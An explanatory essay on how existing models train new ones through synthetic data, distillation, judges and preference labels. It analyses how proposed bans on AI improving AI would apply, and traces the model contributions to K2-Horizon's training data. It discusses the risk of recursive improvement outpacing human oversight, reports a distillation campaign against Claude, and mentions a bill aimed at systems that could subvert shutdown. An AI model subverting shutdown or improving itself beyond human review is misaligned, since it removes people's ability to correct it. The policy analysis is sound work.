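# Synthetic data, distillation and AI feedback as cases of AI improving AI

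## How one model can take part in training another

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, routinely use existing models to train new ones. An existing model may write practice problems for a new one, grade its answers, or supply answers for it to copy. The result is an AI-trained AI, meaning a model whose training signal came at least partly from another model or from an earlier version of itself. Some proposals to restrict AI development would forbid AI systems from improving other AI systems. Anyone who drafts or applies such a rule has to decide which of these practices it covers, and that requires some knowledge of how training works and what passes from one model to the other.

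### Weights and the stages of training

A language model is a function that takes text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its weights are the numbers, from millions to more than a trillion, that determine what the function computes. Training a model means changing its weights, so one model takes part in training another if its output affects the other's weights.

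In pretraining, the first stage, the developer starts from random weights and runs the model over an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, adjusting the weights to give the actual next token a higher probability. Formally, pretraining looks for the weights Θ that maximise Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ), where uᵢ is the i-th token and the k tokens before it are the context (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models*). For a large commercial model this can take months. The resulting model continues text fluently but is awkward to use for anything else. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a pretrained Llama model that is given the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model supplies the right name, then runs on into unrelated scraps of web page.

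Fine-tuning continues the same kind of training on a much smaller set of examples chosen for the purpose, such as questions with good answers. Afterwards, the model answers questions in the manner of the examples.

Reinforcement learning does not need example answers. The model writes its own attempts, each attempt gets a score, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The score can come from a person, another model, or an external verifier. An external verifier is a check that does not depend on a model's judgment, such as comparing an answer with an answer key or testing whether a program runs.

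### Five parts a model can play

*TinyGSM* (Liu, Bubeck and colleagues, 2023) used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to teach school mathematics to Phi-1.5, a small model with 1.3 billion weights. GPT-3.5 was the teacher, the model that supplies the training signal, and Phi-1.5 was the student, the model whose weights change. The test was GSM8K, a standard collection of grade-school word problems that take 2 to 11 steps to solve. It has 7,473 problems for training and about a thousand for testing.

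Synthetic data is training text that a model has written or rewritten. Liu and colleagues, for example, used GPT-3.5 to generate 12.3 million math problems with solutions for about $3,600. Each prompt contained one GSM8K training question, without its solution, and asked for ten similar problems, each followed by a complete Python program that solves it. In one of the results, Kim has 60 crayons, which is four times a number eight smaller than her number of markers. To find the number of markers, the program divides 60 by 4, adds 8 and returns 23. The student model is trained on everything in the data, including the questions, the methods, the variable names and the mistakes, since nobody checked whether the solutions were right.

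Different models can write the problems and the solutions, and the choice of model may matter more for one than for the other. *FLAMES* (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight maths model on 50,000 synthetic problems, replacing either the problem writer or the solution writer. Replacing the solution writer lowered the student's score on MATH, a set of harder problems, by 7.1 points, while replacing the problem writer lowered it by 1.5. On GSM8K, the same changes raised the score slightly, by 2.6 and 1.0 points respectively. The solutions may therefore matter more to the student than the problems, at least on hard problems, but one pair of swaps is weak evidence because the new solution writer may have been a worse substitute than the new problem writer.

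A model can also filter data, whoever wrote it. The filter only accepts or rejects each example and adds no text of its own, but it can still determine how hard the student's training data is. Liu and colleagues filtered by mechanical rules, removing problems that were too short or had no numbers in them, and programs that would not run. They also considered keeping only the problems on which GPT-3.5's repeated answers agreed, but decided against it because the answers agreed only on easy problems. An early 350-million-weight student that scored around 50% on the GSM8K test already got more than 87% of those problems right.

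A developer can train a student to imitate more than the teacher's text. At every position in the crayon solution, the teacher computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, and the student can be trained to match all of them. Suppose that after "60 divided by" the teacher gives 95% to "4" and 3% to "8". The written solution would contain only the "4", while the probabilities would also give the student some indication of which mistakes are near misses. The developer needs access to those probabilities, which companies that sell the use of a model often withhold, and Lambert notes that the two models often have to divide text into tokens in the same way. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that when only the teacher's text is available, the procedure reduces to ordinary fine-tuning on that text. Training on data a model has written therefore differs from imitating a teacher in how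 much information the student receives with each token.

When a model grades outputs, the student writes all the text itself. It attempts the crayon problem, a judge (a model that scores or compares outputs) returns a single number for each attempt, perhaps 7 out of 10, and reinforcement learning shifts the weights towards attempts that score well. Lambert describes a more elaborate version in which a model first writes a rubric for each prompt (a list of criteria with different priorities) and a judge then scores the attempt against it. In school mathematics, a program can check a final answer such as 23 against the answer key, so a judge is useful for what the key leaves out, such as whether the steps make sense or whether a child could follow the explanation.

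The last way a model can take part is by supplying preference labels. The student produces two solutions to the crayon problem, and another model marks the better one, which gives a single bit per pair. The developer usually trains a reward model to predict such labels, then uses the reward model's scores in reinforcement learning. Much of the appeal is lower cost. Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, a human preference label costs a dollar or more and a label from a frontier model costs less than a cent. AI feedback consists of the scores and preference labels that a model gives and a developer uses in training.

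A single training run can combine several of these roles. In *Distill Not Only Data but Also Rewards* (2025), the teacher writes answers, evaluates them and selects the best for fine-tuning the student. The student then goes through reinforcement learning with rewards derived from the structure of the teacher's and the student's responses.

### What "distillation" covers

In the narrow sense, distillation means training a student model to reproduce a teacher model's outputs or output probabilities, though the term is now used more loosely. A student that learns from a judge's grades is not distilling in this narrow sense, since the judge may never have written a solution for it to reproduce.

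Researchers nevertheless apply the term "distillation" to training on a teacher model's grades. *A Survey on Knowledge Distillation of Large Language Models* (2024) includes a teacher's rankings and assessments of the student's work in the knowledge that can be distilled. *LLMR* (2024) presents as knowledge distillation a method in which the teacher only scores text that the student has produced. Lambert lists preference data and verification for reinforcement learning among the common forms of distillation, along with written answers.

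Policy writing also uses "distillation" in the wide sense. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026), a legal commentary, includes the use of frontier models as judges or verifiers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses the Chinese company DeepSeek of a distillation campaign of more than 150,000 exchanges with Anthropic's model, Claude. It says the campaign's targets included grading tasks that made Claude work as a reward model. A developer who gets only grades from a stronger model has distilled it in Anthropic's usage but not in the narrow sense, so a rule that uses the word without defining it leaves unclear whether that developer is covered.

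### Four baselines for "improve"

The case for restricting these practices rests on a worry about human supervision. Van Duijn and colleagues depict the use of synthetic data as a loop: a strong model generates data, a filter selects from it, and a new model trains on the selection and can then generate data for the next round. If each round produced a more capable model and needed little human labour, the rounds could follow one another faster than people could examine the results. Supervisors would then be approving models whose training data and evaluations no person had read, and a fault in one generation could pass to the next if the models judging the data shared it. The loop alone does not lead to any of this. Van Duijn and colleagues warn that closing it brings considerable risk to training stability and performance, so models may also stop improving or get worse. The worry is strongest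 where the new model ends up more capable than the models that trained it, and much weaker where it is only a cheaper copy.

"Improve" can mean doing better than before, better than the teacher or better than the best available model, so a claim of improvement needs to state the comparison. In the school-mathematics run, the student, Phi-1.5, answered 44.6% of the GSM8K test questions correctly before training on the synthetic problems and 68.2% afterwards. GPT-3.5, which had written the problems, scored 77.4%. Liu and colleagues then added a second model of the same size to choose among the student's answers. It began as a copy of the student and learned to estimate whether a solution is correct, using the student's attempts at the human-written training problems and the answer key. For each test question, the student wrote 48 answers and the second model submitted the one it rated highest.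 Together they scored 81.5%, above GPT-3.5 but below GPT-4, the best model in the comparison, which scored 97.0%.

| Better than what? | Score to beat | Student alone (68.2%) | Student with answer picker (81.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student before this training | 44.6% | Yes | Yes |
| The same student trained on human data | Needs a separate training run | Depends on that run | Depends on that run |
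| Its teacher, GPT-3.5 | 77.4% | No | Yes |
| Every existing model | 97.0% (GPT-4) | No | No |

The easiest reading of "improve" to check is that a model is better than it was before, and almost any successful training run satisfies it. A ban based on this reading would cover practically every model that learned anything from another model, including small ones that remain far less capable than their teachers.

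The model needed for a comparison with human data usually does not exist. Someone has to train a second copy of the student on human-written material and test it, after deciding how much material to use. Liu and colleagues considered the 7,473 human-written training problems too few for fine-tuning a language model. Matching the quantity of synthetic data would take 12.3 million human-written problems, which nobody has.

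The measured advantage of model-written text varies a great deal between studies. *MathFusion* (2025) reports that fine-tuning an 8-billion-weight Llama model on the original maths solutions plus GPT-4o-mini's rewrites of them raised its average score by just 1.3 points over fine-tuning on the originals alone. The gap was much wider in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025), which compares human-written solutions with those of a reasoning model, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. Student models trained on the human solutions did far worse on competition mathematics, even after editors had added the missing reasoning steps. One explanation the paper offers is that people write up a solution after they have found it, so conclusions come before the steps that led to them.

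The same paper also compares the human solutions with text from ordinary, non-reasoning models, and finds that which data trains the better student depends on how many tries the test allows. Human-written data does about as well when the student may give 64 answers and submit the most common one, but substantially worse when the student gets a single try.

A student that outperforms its teacher comes closest to the worry about a loop of AI improving AI, because it can be a stronger teacher in the next round. Whether that happened in the mathematics run depends on whether the picker counts as part of the student. Phi-1.5 alone scored 9.2 points below GPT-3.5, and with the picker it scored 4.1 points above. However, the picker changed none of the student's weights, and it drew on human-written problems and answers that GPT-3.5 did not help produce. These results come from only one test of school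 arithmetic.

The most demanding reading is that the trained model must be better than every existing model. This would exempt the mathematics run, with or without the picker, and nearly everything else in AI development, because it covers only runs that set a new record. The standard also changes over time, since a score that leads the field one year may be ordinary the next. A developer can hardly apply it in advance, because it becomes clear only after training whether the rule forbids the run.

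## What proposed bans say about AI improving AI

The phrase "No AIs improving AIs" comes from *A Narrow Path*, a plan that the non-profit ControlAI published in October 2024. The plan aims for at least 20 years in which nobody builds superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than people across a general range of tasks. The phrase is the first of the plan's four conditions. The other three prohibit AIs that can break out of their environment, AIs whose abilities the developer cannot bound in advance, and AIs with superhuman general intelligence.

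Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, gave the reason for the first condition in an interview that month, the Future of Life Institute's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. He argued that any limit on AI is of little use if AIs can improve themselves or each other past it, and that people could not keep up with improvement at machine speed. He accepted that some improvement of AI by AI already happens.

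### A "major role" for "found systems"

The plan narrows the condition in two ways. First, the condition applies only to found systems, ControlAI's term for software produced by mathematical optimisation rather than written by a programmer. A language model is a found system because training determines its weights. Second, the plan forbids such a system only from having "a major role in the research or development of improving AIs".

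The definition of found systems does little to help classify training practices, because teachers, students, judges and reward models are all found systems. The definition excludes handwritten parts of the process, such as the rules Liu and colleagues used to discard maths problems without numbers, or a script that compares an answer with the answer key. How a practice is classified therefore depends almost entirely on what "major role" means.

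The plan's examples of what counts as a major role are extreme cases. An AI system does not have a major role if it writes "trivial functions" or if, like the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, it corrects typos. A language model that trains itself by optimising its parameters (its weights) has a major role. Ordinary training fits neither description, because handwritten code does the optimising and the model supplies the text, scores or labels it uses. A developer could argue that the prohibition does not apply to distillation or AI feedback because no model optimises parameters in either. This argument seems weak, since on that reading the example would describe almost nothing that developers do.

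Synthetic data is the easiest practice to classify. In the school-mathematics run, GPT-3.5 wrote all the synthetic problems and solutions, and the student model's score rose by more than 20 points, so it is hard to call GPT-3.5's role minor. Training the student on a teacher model's probabilities is the same case, except that each token carries more information.

Grading is harder to classify. A judge writes nothing for the student to copy, but if its scores are the only reward, they determine what the student learns to do. Preference labels are also hard to classify, because a developer can mix labels from people and models in any ratio. If models supply a tenth of the labels, it is unclear whether that counts as a major role. Someone would have to set a threshold, perhaps on the share of labels that come from models or on how much of the gain those labels account for. The gain is expensive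 to measure because it takes another training run.

Miotti also said in the interview that the policy would clearly cover GPT-4 considerably helping to develop GPT-5. He said it would not cover using AI to design chips or to transcribe a meeting about AI development. The interviewer asked about an OpenAI researcher who uses code generated by a language model to improve OpenAI's systems. Miotti called that case interesting but did not say whether the policy would cover it. He said the danger increases as people delegate more to a machine they do not understand, and he left the edge cases to the courts.

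In his clear case, GPT-5 is the more capable successor of GPT-4, but the phrase "improving AIs" doesn't require the improved model to be more capable than its teacher. If GPT-4 had taught a small model that stayed far weaker than itself, the small model would still have improved, but it would not have passed any limit that already holds for GPT-4. The condition as worded is therefore closer to an act test, which depends on whether a model took part in training, whatever the result, but the reason behind it suggests an outcome test, which depends on whether the student ended up more capable than its teacher.

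A critic of the plan objected almost immediately that any line between major and minor contributions would be either far too restrictive to implement or far too weak to be useful. For example, many programmers let an AI assistant draft a whole function and then edit it. They could have written it themselves more slowly, so it is unclear how much time the assistant must save before its contribution counts as major. Even a function that searches for good training settings might count as trivial. AI companies would have every incentive to stretch the definition of a minor contribution, since the rule would hinder their basic work. The critic also doubted the benefit of the rule, because the likelihood of an accidental explosion of capabilities is controversial and there are better ways to stop malicious actors.

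ControlAI replied that the definition of found systems addresses much of this. It argued that the rule covers only systems produced by optimisation, so it exempts handwritten software and affects a very small subset of AI activity. The counterargument was that the rule is still onerous because nearly every useful AI system today, including ChatGPT, runs on weights found by optimisation.

The objection was about how much help is too much, and defining which systems count doesn't settle that. The reply and the rejoinder are still right that most of the world's software is handwritten and that the definition exempts it. The objection is somewhat weaker for model-made training data than for code, because a developer can count the examples, scores and labels that came from a model, while nobody can easily measure how much of a programmer's idea came from an assistant.

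A forum post, *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*, proposes a moratorium on autonomous systems without a human in the loop, and especially on AIs "used to either improve themselves or train other AIs". This rule does not include the word "major", and it uses "train" instead of "improve" where one AI works on another. "Train" is much easier to apply because it needs no before-and-after comparison, but it also covers far more, including training that makes a student model worse. The wording leaves open whether a model that trains another would be allowed if a human were in the loop.

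### Human approval as the dividing line

Other texts permit AI systems to improve AI systems if people approve. In the IDAIS-Beijing statement of March 2024, international scientists, including Turing Award recipients, proposed red lines for AI. One of them, as restated in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), is that AI systems must not be able to improve themselves or other AIs unless people explicitly approve and assist. The paper adds that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear.

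The mathematics run shows how much that matters. Liu and colleagues chose the teacher and the student, wrote the prompt and started the training. If approving the run is enough, they did so, and the red line permits this run along with practically all synthetic data, distillation and AI feedback in use. If a person has to approve what the model contributes, the run could not practically have complied, because reading 12.3 million problems at one minute each would take about 205,000 hours, or roughly a hundred years of full-time work. Intermediate standards are possible, such as having a person read a random sample, which could catch a common fault but would probably miss a rare one.

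Approval also doesn't depend on how capable the student model becomes, since a person can approve one whether or not it surpasses its teacher. A clause about new systems with abilities similar to or greater than their maker's would add a test of the outcome and exclude most small students.

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a 2026 draft law for the United Kingdom, makes the most detailed attempt to define approval and comes closest to naming the training practices one by one. It would make it an offence to engage intentionally in an "ASI precursor accelerant" (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), and would require the Secretary of State to specify automated AI research and development as one. Section 6 defines this as the objective of enabling AI systems "acting with material autonomy" to carry out AI research and development to a substantial extent, and then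 lists activities that count.

| Practice | Matching words in section 6 | What a person would have to specify or approve beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | "generate or synthesise data" | The prompts and the kind of data |
| Distillation | "training signals" | The teacher, the student and what the student has to match |
| Grading by a judge | "training signals"; also "feedback, reward" mechanisms if a model designs the scoring | The rubric and how scores become rewards |
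| Preference labels | "training signals" | The grounds for preferring one output |

The last column follows from the definition of material autonomy. The definition requires that the AI system determine or materially influence the objectives, agenda, designs or methods of the research, and that no person specified or approved these "in advance of each material stage". A developer who settles the method beforehand therefore stays outside the definition, however much data the model writes. The mathematics run would be lawful on this reading because people had fixed the method in a prompt, even though GPT-3.5 greatly influenced the data.

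In the opposite case, a developer tells an AI agent to raise a student model's mathematics score by any means. The agent decides what kinds of problem to generate, trains the student, looks at the errors, changes the data and trains again. If nobody approves the changes, the process falls within the definition.

Many real projects would fall somewhere between these two. Suppose a person approves the agent's plan at the start, and the agent then rewrites its own prompts after every round. The draft leaves open whether each rewrite begins a new "material stage", and it does not define "substantial extent". Rubrics raise a similar difficulty. When a model writes a new rubric for each prompt, the person has approved the use of model-written rubrics but none of the individual criteria. A court could find that the person approved the method, or that the model designed the reward.

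Section 6 sets a surprisingly low standard for approval. An employee who approves every stage without understanding it would apparently satisfy the text. Section 5, on dangerous skills, treats an AI system as acting independently when a person's involvement is "nominal or perfunctory" or falls short of meaningful direction. Adding similar wording to section 6 would fix much of the problem, though it would again raise the question of what counts as meaningful approval.

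Another oddity is that section 6 defines an objective, while the offence consists of activities. A developer might argue that the objective was a better mathematics tutor, not automated research. The prosecution would answer that the draft lists generating data among the research activities, so enabling a system to do that autonomously is enough. The distinction matters because the maximum penalty is life imprisonment for an individual and, for a company, £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

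### Rules about what the student can do

A second set of rules in the same draft can apply to a student model whether or not any model acted autonomously. The draft lists four "precursor skills": carrying out cyberattacks, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as weapons. Developers would have to take precautions against material improvements in these skills. An improvement is material if a qualified evaluator would see a meaningful increase in "the AI system's capacity" for that skill.

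That wording appears to compare the system with itself at an earlier time. A student model that learns to break into networks by imitating a stronger model gains nothing its teacher lacked, so an outcome test would allow it, even though the student's own capacity has increased. The precautions would cover this student, as well as one that learned the same skill from manuals written by people. School mathematics is not on the list, but the regulations must also deal with abilities that are liable to produce gains in a listed skill. Evaluators would have to determine empirically whether mathematical reasoning is one of those abilities.

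The required precautions include screening training data "by reasonable automated or systematic means". The obvious tool is a language model that reads each example and rejects the dangerous ones, though a keyword search might be enough. A model used this way takes part in training, so a strict version of "No AIs improving AIs" could forbid a safety measure that ControlAI's later draft encourages.

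None of this is close to becoming law in Britain. ControlAI wrote the text with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the bill in September 2026 as a private member's bill, a type that very rarely becomes law, as Pinsent Masons notes in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that the government would not support the bill but had not ruled out narrower measures on national security risks.

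In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. MeriTalk reported that it would prohibit systems that surpass human intelligence, could overthrow governments or have dangerous capabilities such as subverting a shutdown command. This kind of prohibition would apply to the finished system, regardless of whether people or models had supplied the training signal. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist. Whether the pause covered a small distilled student would depend on whether the student counted as advanced, and its teacher would be relevant only if the definition of "advanced" took it into account.

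Another proposal, which appears in a post of 10 June 2026 by Willison (2026), would bar the company with the top-ranked model from using it for work on frontier AI, while giving everyone else access to it. The leading company could not use its best model as a teacher or judge for the next one, but every competitor could. The frontier could still advance under this rule, although the proposer argues that "by definition" it would not. A competitor could combine the top model's data and grades with its own research and build something better than the top model. The leading company could also make progress with its second-best model or with human work alone. The rule would more reliably narrow the leader's advantage, which the proposer also wants. The proposer does not favour slowing AI self-improvement, and offers the rule as what people who do favour it ought to accept.

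### Rules about methods and research

A November 2025 draft international agreement by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) restricts research that improves the "methods used to create frontier models", which it says include data generation. It also counts iterative self-play, in which a model learns by playing against versions of itself, as a training run, so the agreement's limits on computation apply to it. A whitelist lists techniques that remain permitted.

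This draws an unusual line between using a training method and looking for a better one. A developer who follows the published recipe for synthetic mathematics problems is using a method, which the research restriction need not cover. *FLAMES* replaced the problem writer and then the solution writer to see which mattered more. That is a search for a better method, so it would probably count as restricted research even though the student was small. Distillation and AI feedback are training methods too, so the same distinction presumably applies to them. The whitelist could settle doubtful cases in advance, for instance by permitting distillation into models below a certain size. Someone would have to keep it up to date, and a technique that is harmless with a weak teacher may not be harmless with a strong one.

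Most American proposals of 2026 address automated research, which only partly overlaps with AI-made training signals. A model that writes training code is doing research work, even if none of its text is used to train the student model. An AI judge that scores a million answers supplies the whole training signal, though most people wouldn't call that research. The British draft covers both because it lists data, training signals and reward mechanisms as parts of research. If a law mentioned only "automated AI research and development", it would be unclear whether it covered the AI judge.

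The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, from Representatives George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan, would monitor how capable frontier systems are becoming at doing AI research on their own. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a press release from the Office of Rep. George Whitesides, raises concerns about AI running experiments, writing code and driving research inside the companies. The practices it lists do not include supplying answers or grades for another model to learn from, though a model that "drives research" might well do so as part of that work.

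Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* sets out recommendations from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, in seven areas. The areas include transparency about automated AI research, a government better able to understand it, and technology for verifying agreements between parties that distrust each other. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, welcomes the list because, as he puts it, the world is driving AI with an accelerator and no brake pedal. None of the seven areas is a ban on AI improving AI. A transparency rule still raises the problem of definition, because a company that must report its automated research has to know whether that includes using a judge model to grade a student model's answers.

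## Tracing which models helped make a new model

To apply any of these rules to a model, someone has to list the other models used in its training, including any that only sorted the data. This is unusually easy for the six language models in *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The K2 team released most of the training data and the code that produced it, so an outsider can trace much of the data to its source. Four of the six models were pretrained on the same 22 trillion tokens of text, about 10 trillion of which the team counts as synthetic.

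### Extraction, filtering and deduplication

Existing models can help make a new one as early as the step where a developer turns source files into plain text. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), from the Korean company SK Telecom, describes using a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, to recover the text of PDF files for a training set of about 8.2 trillion tokens. The model adds nothing to the text when it works properly, but its misreadings end up in the training set.

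To decide which pages to keep, the K2 team next ran three classifiers (models that sort or score text) over 7.75 billion web documents, or 6.75 trillion tokens. It converted each classifier's score to one of 20 levels and used the highest of the three to set the document's quality tier, so a page could reach the top tier with a high score from just one classifier. That tier held 980 billion tokens, about 15% of the total. The team took this method from Nemotron-CC, Nvidia's collection of filtered and rewritten web text.

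One of the three classifiers comes from FineWeb-Edu, a 2024 collection of educational web pages. The classifier learned to predict the ratings that Llama 3, a model from Meta, had given to a sample of pages. Meta had used an earlier Llama to label pages for Llama 3's own quality filter. Llama 3's ratings helped determine which human writing the K2-Horizon models were trained on, though neither Llama wrote any of the training text in this role.

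Deduplication usually involves no model. Software compares the documents and drops the copies. When two of K2-Horizon's sources held the same document, a fixed order of priority determined which copy stayed. Deduplication by meaning is an exception, because a model first turns each document into a list of numbers so that software can find paraphrases.

A complete list would also include some very minor contributors. The K2 team added a few questions to its best web pages, such as how many times the letter "g" occurs, and had a program compute the answers. The team presents these answers as computed rather than generated by a model, but the program relied on spaCy, a language toolkit with a small trained model that labels verbs and names. That model is a found system by ControlAI's definition, though hardly anyone would describe its work as AI improving AI.

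### Rewriting existing pages

In rephrasing, a developer has a model rewrite the content of an existing page in another form, such as questions and answers. *K2-V2* (2025), the report on K2-Horizon's predecessor, describes about 950 billion words of question-answer pairs that Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small French model, generated from documents in the training set. The team called its pretraining approach conservative and held that synthetic data is effective when derived from existing documents.

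Other developers have gone much further. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on 17 trillion tokens. DatologyAI, an outside company, prepared all the data and generated more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text for the Trinity models. About 6.5 trillion of those were rephrased web pages, made with methods that build on *BeyondWeb* (2025), a study of synthetic data for pretraining at this scale.

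A developer can also end up training on rephrased text without running a rephrasing model, because public datasets already contain it. *KORMo* (2025), a paper about an open Korean-English model, lists a trillion tokens of synthetic text from Nemotron-CC, which made up nearly 30% of the model's pretraining data. Mistral-Nemo-12B-Instruct had written that text from Nemotron-CC's better pages.

K2-Horizon draws on later versions of the same collection. About three quarters of the Nemotron-CC tokens the team kept are rephrasings, translations or question-answer pairs. The team's figure of 10 trillion synthetic tokens apparently leaves these out. In the mix on which the team based its final recipe, its own synthetic maths, code and new documents make up about 9 trillion of 22 trillion tokens (41%), and instruction data brings the total close to 10 trillion. The team puts the rewritten Nemotron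 pages in its "web" category. If that reading is right, models wrote more of the training set than the 10 trillion figure suggests.

### New documents and worked solutions

The K2 team also had models write documents that had no human original. The team started with questions people had asked on Quora or typed into Google, and a language model wrote five deeper follow-up questions to each, about 6 million in all. For each question, a search system found eight relevant documents. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, whose weights anyone can download, then used those documents to write a text of a specified kind, such as a lesson plan or a legal memorandum.

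Several models contribute to even a single lesson plan from this process. GPT-OSS-120B wrote the text, another model call supplied the question, and the search system used a trained model to match questions with passages. The quality classifiers had already chosen many of the pages available to the search system. A record that named only GPT-OSS-120B would omit the other steps that influenced what it wrote about.

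For mathematics, the team collected about 250 million problems, over 80% of which came from programs that fill in templates. Two models, GPT-OSS-120B and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, wrote solutions that included their reasoning. GPT-OSS-120B then rewrote Qwen3's solutions as study guides and dialogues, so these documents combine Qwen3's mathematics with GPT-OSS-120B's prose.

No comparable stock of programming problems existed, so GPT-OSS-120B wrote 259 million of them. Each prompt combined a known algorithm, a piece of real code and randomly chosen settings such as difficulty and subject, because a model simply asked for problem after problem tends to repeat itself. Even so, 73% of the problems ended with "Good luck!", a phrase the team removed.

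Some worked solutions went into mid-training, a shorter stage after pretraining that uses more carefully chosen data and longer documents. For this stage, the team took about 21 million accepted pull requests (proposed changes to a software project) and had a larger Qwen model write the reasoning a developer might have had before each change. Only this reasoning is synthetic, since the code comes from the original projects. The same Qwen model also worked through programming tasks as an agent, running commands and editing files, and the new models trained on records of those sessions.

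| Stage | Model | Contribution | Size of the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | FineWeb-Edu and two other classifiers | Quality scores for web pages | 6.75 trillion tokens scored |
| Pretraining | Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B | Solutions to maths problems | 1.2 trillion tokens |
| Pretraining | GPT-OSS-120B, working from Qwen3-32B's solutions | Study guides and dialogues | 2.1 trillion |
| Pretraining | GPT-OSS-120B | Documents based on retrieved pages | 3.2 trillion |
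| Pretraining | GPT-OSS-120B | Programming problems with shorter solutions | 0.76 trillion |
| Mid-training | GPT-OSS-120B | Programming problems with longer solutions | 0.54 trillion |
| Mid-training | Qwen3.5-397B | Reasoning behind code changes, and agent sessions | 0.25 trillion |

The team did not check most of the solutions. It argues that each token in a document is a separate training example of what should follow the preceding text, so a solution with a wrong answer still contains thousands of good examples, and a slip such as 2 + 2 = 5 is ordinary noise. This argument is reasonable for scattered mistakes but much weaker for a mistake that the teacher model makes every time, because the student model will learn it as a rule.

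The team's agent sessions show how easily this happens. In every session the project files were in a folder called "/workspace", and the student learned to look there. When the files were elsewhere and the task description didn't include their location, the student needed twice as many commands and its pass rate fell by 40%. The team fixed this by varying the folder. A consistent flaw in a teacher's reasoning would be harder to notice.

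### What the synthetic text was worth

A list of contributors doesn't show how much any of them mattered. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), from Microsoft, describes a test of how much synthetic text helped. Two models trained on the same total number of tokens, but one went through a fixed set of synthetic text 4 times and the other 12 times, so the first trained on more new web text. The model with 12 passes did better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Extra passes over the synthetic text therefore helped more than new web text, at least for that exam.

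However, Microsoft's models that trained only on synthetic data, with no web text, did worse on tests of factual knowledge and made up more false statements. This may be because the synthetic text gave plenty of practice in reasoning but covered fewer facts than the web does.

The K2 team compared three mixes of data. In its trials with 1.5-billion-weight models, a mix with a lot of instruction data averaged 40.5 over 13 benchmarks, against 36.6 for a mix with more web text. The team then used results from many small models to predict the scores of a 31-billion-weight model. This time the web-heavy mix came out ahead, with a predicted 57.4 against 55.1, and the team chose that mix. These are long extrapolations, to about 20 times the size and 340 times the training data of the largest model used for the loss forecasts.

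This comparison can't show what a model would have scored without synthetic text, because all three mixes contained a lot of it. The team's own synthetic maths, code and documents made up about 41% of the web-heavy mix and about half of each of the others, and the web text itself included model-written rewrites. The small runs gave the opposite ranking from the full-size forecast. This matters more to a regulator than the scores, because a rule that depends on how much a teacher contributed to the gain would encourage developers to estimate that contribution on a small model.

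It is also unclear how capable the generator needs to be. A 7-billion-weight model wrote the question-answer pairs for K2-V2, while K2-Horizon relied mainly on a model with about 120 billion weights, but the projects differ in too many other ways to compare the two generators. The K2 team says that a strong teacher is essential for agent work and that its models improved when it used Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, two new Chinese models, to write tasks and sessions for fine-tuning. Rephrasing probably requires a less capable model, because the source text already contains the facts. A rephrasing model could be much weaker than its student, so a rule that covered only stronger teachers would miss it.

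### Whether a filter counts

The classifiers are the hardest entries to judge. A filter that sorts human writing can't give the student any fact or method that wasn't already in the writing. It also supplies very little information. Accepting or rejecting each of 7.75 billion documents comes to 7.75 billion bits, just under a gigabyte, while the mostly model-written datasets that the K2 team released take up about 16 terabytes.

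But a small amount of information can have a large effect. A preference label is also a single bit, and it would be odd to exempt AI feedback for that reason. A developer who keeps only the top 15% of the web trains a different model from one who keeps everything, and if the filter was trained on Llama 3's ratings, Llama 3 contributed to that difference. It is hard to see how an act test could exempt such a filter.

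The K2 team's practice suggests that developers already see using a model to filter training data differently from using one to write it. The team removed text written by Llama models from one group of public instruction datasets and text written by a Qwen model from another, plausibly because of licence terms. But it sorted its web pages with the FineWeb-Edu classifier, which was trained on Llama 3's ratings.

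The best place for the line is probably between filters that sort human writing and filters that sort a model's output. If filters on human writing counted, a ban would cover almost every model trained on a modern web collection and discourage developers from screening out dangerous material. Exempting filters on model output would leave a serious loophole. A developer could have a weak model write a huge number of attempts and a strong model pick out the few good ones, and the selection might account for most of what a student model trained on those learned.

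K2-Horizon's training data includes a mild version of this. Two copies of GPT-OSS-120B role-played tutoring sessions. The student copy attempted a hard maths problem, and the tutor copy, which had the reference answer, responded until it accepted an attempt. The team kept only the sessions that ended with the tutor's acceptance. Sessions grew longer when the team set the tutor to reason less, but the team didn't check whether the student was making mistakes or the tutor was failing to recognise correct answers.

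Some models help even more indirectly. To forecast the value of its three mixes, the K2 team trained 33 small models on each, or 99 in all. These models neither wrote nor sorted any documents. People used the forecasts to choose the proportions of the final mix, so this looks more like an experiment than like teaching. The MIRI draft, which restricts research into training methods, would be a more natural way to regulate this than a rule about AI-made training signals.

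### Where the record runs out

Most developers publish much less than the K2 team. In July 2026, the American company Thinking Machines released Inkling, a model with 975 billion weights that it had pretrained on 45 trillion tokens. According to the announcement, post-training (the stage after pretraining) began with a round of fine-tuning that used synthetic data from open-weight models "including Kimi K2.5", a Chinese model. The announcement doesn't say that Kimi K2.5 had any part in pretraining, and it doesn't name the other models that the word "including" implies.

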